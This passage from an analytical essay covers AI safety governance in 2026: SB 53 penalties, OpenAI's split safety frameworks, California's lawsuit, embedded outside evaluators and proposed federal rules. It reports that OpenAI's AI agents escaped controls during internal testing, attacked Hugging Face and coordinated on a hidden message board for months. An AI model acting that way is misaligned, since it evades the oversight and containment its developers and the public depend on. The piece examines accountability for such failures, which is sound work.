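A partner with opposed interests loses money if the developer interprets the facts in its own favour. The managers with the safety test faced no such opponent. But Microsoft was protecting its licence and revenue, and would have had no reason to sue if OpenAI had released a dangerous model on time. The two companies could also rewrite the clause whenever they both wanted to, without consulting the people it supposedly protected.

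### Fining a developer for breaking its own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets AI developers write their own rules and makes those rules binding. It applies in full to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make false or misleading statements about its compliance.

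Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. If the law deters such a company, it is probably because a lawsuit would expose internal documents and end with a judge saying publicly that the company had broken its word. In the reputation model, the main effect is to raise q, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and the fine adds little to the cost.

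A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex soon tested the law. OpenAI released the model, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it did not think this model could.

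OpenAI may have described its intentions accurately, but it was interpreting its own trigger after it had a product to sell, much like the legislature that decides a modern two-wheeler is not a bicycle. The Midas Project could only complain, but the attorney general could have sued, and a court could then have ruled on OpenAI's interpretation. No penalty over the model is publicly known. In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the release among its doubts about the company's compliance.

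### Why a larger fine can produce a weaker rule

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer can publish a strict framework or a weak one. The strict one earns it extra trust worth 2, but it expects a 30 per cent chance of breaking it at some point, compared with 5 per cent for the weak one. If f is the penalty for a breach, the developer prefers the strict framework only if

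2 − 0.30f ≥ −0.05f,

which means f can be no more than 8. Above that, a legislature that raises the penalty gets better compliance with a worse rule. Fixed minimum requirements avoid the problem, and SB 53 has some, since it lists the subjects that a framework must cover. It leaves the developer to decide how strict to be about each.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the prediction. In May 2026, three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document. Not For Private Gain compared the two.

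| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No duty to stop |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to the group |
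| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks the rules in the right-hand column. Those rules don't include the duty to halt development, which is the strongest promise in the older document. They also omit most of that document's coverage of internal use, although OpenAI's worst known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during internal testing.

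The comparison comes from a critic of OpenAI, and there are innocent reasons for a second document. A lawyer would not want the company to risk prosecution over loose language written for researchers, and one text had to satisfy two governments. OpenAI also kept to parts of the older framework when no fine was at stake, for example by pausing some work on Astra in August. The fine is so small that it can hardly explain the weaker text on its own, but fear of a public finding of breach could have had the same effect.

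Anthropic also has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. A separate document need not be a weaker one, so thezvi goes too far in taking this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". But having two documents probably meant that in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the text that California enforces.

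### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. Neither ground depends on what OpenAI chose to put in a framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. He counts 80 known incidents.

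California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost far more than $1 million. If he wins, a developer will gain less by moving its strongest promises out of the document it files with the state, because a court could hold it to those promises anyway. Developers might then make fewer promises anywhere.

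OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has investigated the problem openly. It says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on these claims.

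California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Delaware's legislature relaxed its rules for controlling shareholders when companies threatened to leave. Bonta still sued, but he did so four months after the attack and with public opinion on his side.

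### Auditors in Illinois and fines in Europe

Illinois has added a requirement that large developers undergo outside audits. Auditors can see internal records that watchdog groups have to guess at, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it followed a procedure it skipped. However, auditors don't judge the framework itself, so a company that promised little can pass an honest audit.

The European Union's AI Act depends less on what developers volunteer. It requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, whether or not they have promised to. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the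 developer with $40 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

These are the strongest formal powers that any government holds over AI developers' safety rules, but the Commission might not use them. In 2016, when it had the power to propose fines for Spain and Portugal, it proposed setting them at zero.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

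Laws and lawsuits depend on somebody finding out what a developer did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading AI company admit a team of outside evaluators and give them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

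Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls and to outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit), but like the 2023 commitments it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed how to pace the race.

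CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo has the most detailed published terms of the four, so its arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

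| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
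| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work |

The terms for METR are better than those Anthropic first sought. CNA's report says that both companies had wanted significant control over what outsiders published, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators cannot share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

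OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

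The restriction on conversations may matter more than the list of subjects. According to NPR's story, reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them and is not pre-approved. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety research group. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Still, OpenAI's directors got their best evidence about Altman in 2023 from executives who did not go through him. An employee with similar doubts about a safety test would now have to raise them with the company involved.

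### How much can six people find?

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company. METR's six have to keep up with Anthropic's internal documents and run their own tests, while large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

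Krell is right about isolated problems and less so about widespread ones. Suppose the six can read 30 per cent of the relevant documents. If a breach appears in only one document, they have a 30 per cent chance of seeing it. If it appears in five, and they choose what to read at random, their chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

OpenAI's agents used their message board for two months and left traces in several teams' records, so a small group reading all of those records might well have noticed the board before July. A decision to reinterpret a threshold, made in one meeting, would be much harder to find.

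An evaluator who finds a breach can publish it, but cannot stop a training run or impose a fine. In the reputation model, evaluators raise q and change nothing else, so they cannot deter a breach when the gain from it exceeds the value of the company's reputation.

### Who pays the inspectors and who can send them home

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic rules out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. METR seems to qualify. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to pay six people for a long time without a fee from Anthropic. But an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also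 hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. McCallum's point about central banks applies here too. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have authority that METR lacks, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

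If Anthropic revoked METR's access, METR could say publicly what had happened, and customers, journalists and attorneys general would ask what Anthropic was hiding. Gyges wrote before Anthropic had published its terms, which include a right to dispute redactions that makes a quiet dismissal less likely. METR used its independence that autumn to publish an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration that was inconvenient for a company about to sell shares, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

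A fixed term makes it easier for a company to end outside inspection. Apollo's project at OpenAI lasts four months, and OpenAI will then choose whether to offer another. Declining to renew a pilot attracts much less attention than expelling an inspector, and an organisation that hopes for renewal has a reason to be tactful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, so readers will at least learn which questions Apollo could not pursue.

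### Asking for a law

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to turn parts of this voluntary system into law. In the essay that announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before they trained it or used it internally.
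- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
- Every leading company would have embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The power to block would cover training and internal use as well as release. That would close the gap in OpenAI's procedures, which required approval for a release but not for an experiment. A legal waiting period would also bind companies that have not promised to wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait does not bind Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every American company had to wait, a company that wants to be careful would lose little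 to its domestic rivals by doing so.

Amodei wants the law to leave other forms of enforcement in place. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. If compliance ruled out liability, a developer could answer a case like Bonta's by showing that it had filed the right documents.

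OpenAI has taken different positions on regulation at different times. In September the company called for mandatory national rules, including evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On 4 November its policy chief, Chris Lehane, proposed enforceable standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). According to the same article, in 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that included a shutdown requirement.

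Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. They complain that OpenAI paused training in September without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful. But they write about standards shared among developers, and do not ask for a law or government power to stop anyone.

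### Can a number replace a judgement?

OpenAI's proposal does include an unusually precise trigger. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If the probability were one half, the perplexity would be 2, so a lower number means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough.

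Outsiders could check a perplexity figure much more easily than a claim that a model is "sufficiently" safe. They would first have to agree on the test text, because a model scores better on material that resembles its training data, and a developer that chose the text could influence the result. Two models with the same perplexity can also pose different levels of danger if one has had more training in using tools or carrying out long tasks. OpenAI accepts that developers would need other evaluations and some judgement. When its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on 22 November, he did not say what the first limit should be (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

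### The case against binding rules

Some opponents distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative procedure, which would give companies some protection against arbitrary orders but would not protect the public from an agency too timid to block a model.

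Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors who cannot afford as many lawyers. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare most start-ups, including his. But they would make it more expensive to catch up with the leaders, and Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, could bear that expense more easily than a newcomer.

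Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, goes further, claiming that Anthropic or people connected with it control all the outside evaluators. Shared donors and friendships do not amount to control, and METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against the claim. A milder version is more persuasive. If a law requires licensed evaluators and most of the qualified ones come from the same small circle, Anthropic will know the inspectors better than its competitors will. The government could reduce this advantage by assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting each company choose its own.

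Another objection is that a 90-day wait could help China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If each wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The real delay would be shorter, because other research would continue during the wait. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, but a law that slows American companies is certain to bind them, while the effect of export controls depends on how well officials enforce them.

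President Trump opposes broad restrictions, so supporters need enough votes to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. Even if every Democrat agreed, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks supermajorities may already exist for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Neither would let the government stop a training run, but whistleblower protection would help an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list and has seen something the assessors have not.
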